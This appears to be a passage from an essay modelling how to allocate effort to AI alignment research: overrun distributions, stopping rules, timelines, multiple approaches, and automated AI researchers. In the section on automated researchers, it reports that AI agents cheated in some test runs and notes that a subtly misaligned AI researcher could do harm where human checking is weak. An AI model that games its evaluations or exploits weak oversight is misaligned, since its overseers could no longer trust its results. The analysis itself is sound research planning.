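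The direction of this result is sound, but the exact figures are doubtful. He measures the return by the probability density, which is the chance of finishing on a given day as judged before the project began. A team whose project is still unfinished should instead use the hazard, which is the chance of finishing that day given that the project isn't finished yet. If the team replaces each abandoned project with a new one of the same kind, it finishes the most projects per year by stopping work on a project when the hazard falls to the team's average rate of success. The table compares the two rules and also applies the second to B and C.

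| Overrun factor | Bernhardsson's stopping point | Stopping point using the hazard | Share finished using the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, median 1, sigma 1 | 320% | 173% | 71% |
| Lognormal, median 1, sigma 1.4 | 72% | 49% | 31% |
| B: Pareto, 1.3 | – | 330% | 79% |
| C: Pareto, 0.92 | – | 310% | 65% |

Under both Pareto factors, even C with its infinite mean, a team should drop an agenda at a little over three times its estimate.

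These rules need an initial estimate, and some alignment agendas don't have a credible one. A team can give such an agenda a small budget and keep doubling it until the work succeeds. Even if the team has to start from scratch each time, it will spend less than four times what the agenda requires, as long as the first budget was not too large.

### Early work and several approaches at once

Advanced AI may come soon or much later, and a planner has to divide her effort between the two cases. Cotton-Barratt compared them in 2015, defining soon as within two decades and later as the five decades after that. The value of a little extra work on either case is the probability of that case times the chance that the work makes the difference. Under a log-uniform prior over required effort, that chance is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total effort the field will have spent by the deadline.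 An earlier deadline leaves less time, so x is smaller and extra work is more likely to make the difference.

He asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. At the median, AI soon was 0.22 times as likely as AI later, work aimed at it was 1.5 times as relevant, and AI later would receive 10 times as much total effort. The product is 3.3, so work on AI soon was about three times as valuable. In a second model, where work today also attracts more work tomorrow, work on AI later was about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two. Individual estimates varied enough to reverse the answer, and those for the ratio of total effort ranged from 1.4 to 30.

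The overrun correction barely changes this comparison. If the totals are 100 researcher-years for the soon case and 1,000 for the later one, C lowers the first ratio from 3.3 to 2.9, because a budget of 100 is close enough to the lower bound to lose some density. Changing the beliefs about timing has a much larger effect. If the planner thinks AI soon is as likely as AI later and keeps the other estimates, the two models give ratios of 15 and 3, and both favour the soon case.

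The deadline matters more for alignment than the total effort required, and a planner who doesn't know the deadline can include that uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose the field will have spent 100, 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years when the deadline arrives, with equal probability. Her chance of success averages 40%, the same as if she knew the figure would be 1,000. But a little extra effort now raises that chance by 3.7 times as much as it would if she knew, and 90% of the increase comes from the case where the field has spent only 100. Under C the multiple is 3.3. An uncertain deadline therefore makes early, direct work more attractive, whatever she believes about overruns.

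For problems without a deadline, extra effort only brings the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt considers a single funder who can pay for research now or keep the money for a year and earn interest. If the marginal chance of success is k/z, the funder should invest until total spending reaches kB/i, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier and i is the interest rate. The planner's k at 1,000 researcher-years is 0.145, or 0.125 under C, so at 3% interest total spending should reach 4.8B, or 4.2B under C. Applying this to alignment would make sense only if a late solution were nearly as good as one on time, which hardly anyone who worries about catastrophe believes.

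The planner also has to choose how many approaches to fund. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who can spend resources to think up new approaches, each of which may be valid or flawed. A valid approach succeeds quickly if the problem is easy and slowly if it is hard, so failure might be due to a flawed approach or a hard problem.

If the solver knows how hard the problem is, she should work on each approach up to a fixed limit and then abandon it for good. If she doesn't know, she should return to earlier approaches. When a second approach fails, she thinks it more likely that the problem is hard, so the first failure counts less against the first approach. In one of Wu's examples, the solver works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12, and then divides her effort between the two for a while. The effort she puts into each existing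 approach before looking for a new one rises with the number of approaches she has tried.

Wu's model suits alignment fairly well, since researchers can't tell whether a stalled agenda was a mistake or just needed longer. It suggests a funder should keep the notes and, if possible, the people from agendas she closes. Overruns would strengthen the case for this, since someone who gives more weight to the hard case should spend longer on each approach before looking for another. The model has only two levels of difficulty, though, so it can't represent a tail. Wu also finds that someone who works for a share of the reward tries fewer new approaches than the funder would like, which is a reason to pay researchers for starting new agendas early on.

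### Do AI researchers add to the total?

Everything so far has counted human researchers, but AI systems can now do some of the work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports an August test in which Claude agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on another model, for ten kinds of failure such as deception, flattery and privacy violations. The agents improved the benchmark results for all ten without degrading the model's general abilities.

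According to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026), the AI agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, depending on the failure. They also beat the proposals of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the researchers could not revise their proposals after submitting them, while the agents went through many rounds, so Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison. A later check found behaviour that counted as cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs.

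The agents' lower cost could greatly increase the planner's total effort. The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* reports that the agents cost about $4 an hour and the human researchers $150, so the same money buys about 37.5 times as many agent hours. If each agent hour were worth a human hour, her total effort would go up by that factor and her chance of success by 31 percentage points, with or without the correction.

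They almost certainly don't all count. The study has a narrower title on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) explain there that they chose these failures because public benchmarks already measure them. They contrast these failures with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't report, where the people checking an automated researcher's work could miss its mistakes.

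In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) similarly distinguishes between running experiments, working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and making particular systems more aligned. He thinks experiments are the most obvious fit for current AI, and the three types differ in what automating them requires and in how much damage a subtly misaligned AI researcher could do.

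The work that AI can't speed up limits how much it can help. Suppose that people must do half of the required effort and agents can do the other half 37.5 times as cheaply. The same money then goes 1.9 times as far, and the chance of success rises by 5.8 points, compared with 31 if agents could do all the work. If agents can do 90% of it, the gain is 18 points. A planner would need to know what share agents can do, and the August study doesn't supply it, because it contains only problems that were already well defined.

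The share of work that agents take over also affects the overrun factor. Research estimates are probably off by the largest factors for defining a goal and finding a way to measure it. If agents take over the predictable half, the work left for people will overrun by a larger factor than the project as a whole. The planner should then lean towards the heavier-tailed stand-ins for the remaining work, and not assume that experiments that take little effort have shortened the tail.

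If better models are better at alignment research, a slowdown also delays their help. Amodei's plan avoids part of this problem because Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to capabilities research, so the company can use a new model for alignment work from the first day.

### If alignment comes in parts

The August study also counts against treating alignment as all-or-nothing. Closing 60% of the gap on deception is presumably worth something even if nobody closes the rest. Cotton-Barratt showed that a field of many separate problems gives roughly logarithmic returns, so the planner can read her curve as the share of the field's value achieved, without assuming a moment at which alignment is solved. Her 40% becomes 40% of the possible benefit, C lowers it to 31%, and an extra 10% of effort still adds 0.83 percentage points, so nothing important changes.

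But the parts may all be necessary. If a model that is honest and respects privacy can still cause a disaster by seeking power, the benefits of solving each part can't just be added together. Suppose alignment has three parts of independent difficulty, each with the planner's original range and its own budget of 1,000 researcher-years. Her chance of solving all three is 0.4 cubed, or 6.4%. Under C it is 2.9%, so the correction now cuts her chance by more than half.

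The value of extra effort falls too. A little more work on one part helps only if the other two succeed, and under C that is 41% less likely. So the overrun factor leaves the value of a researcher-year unchanged when alignment is one problem or a collection of separate ones, but cuts it sharply when alignment has several parts that must all succeed. The drop is smaller if the parts tend to be easy or hard together, as they would if they all depended on the same insight.
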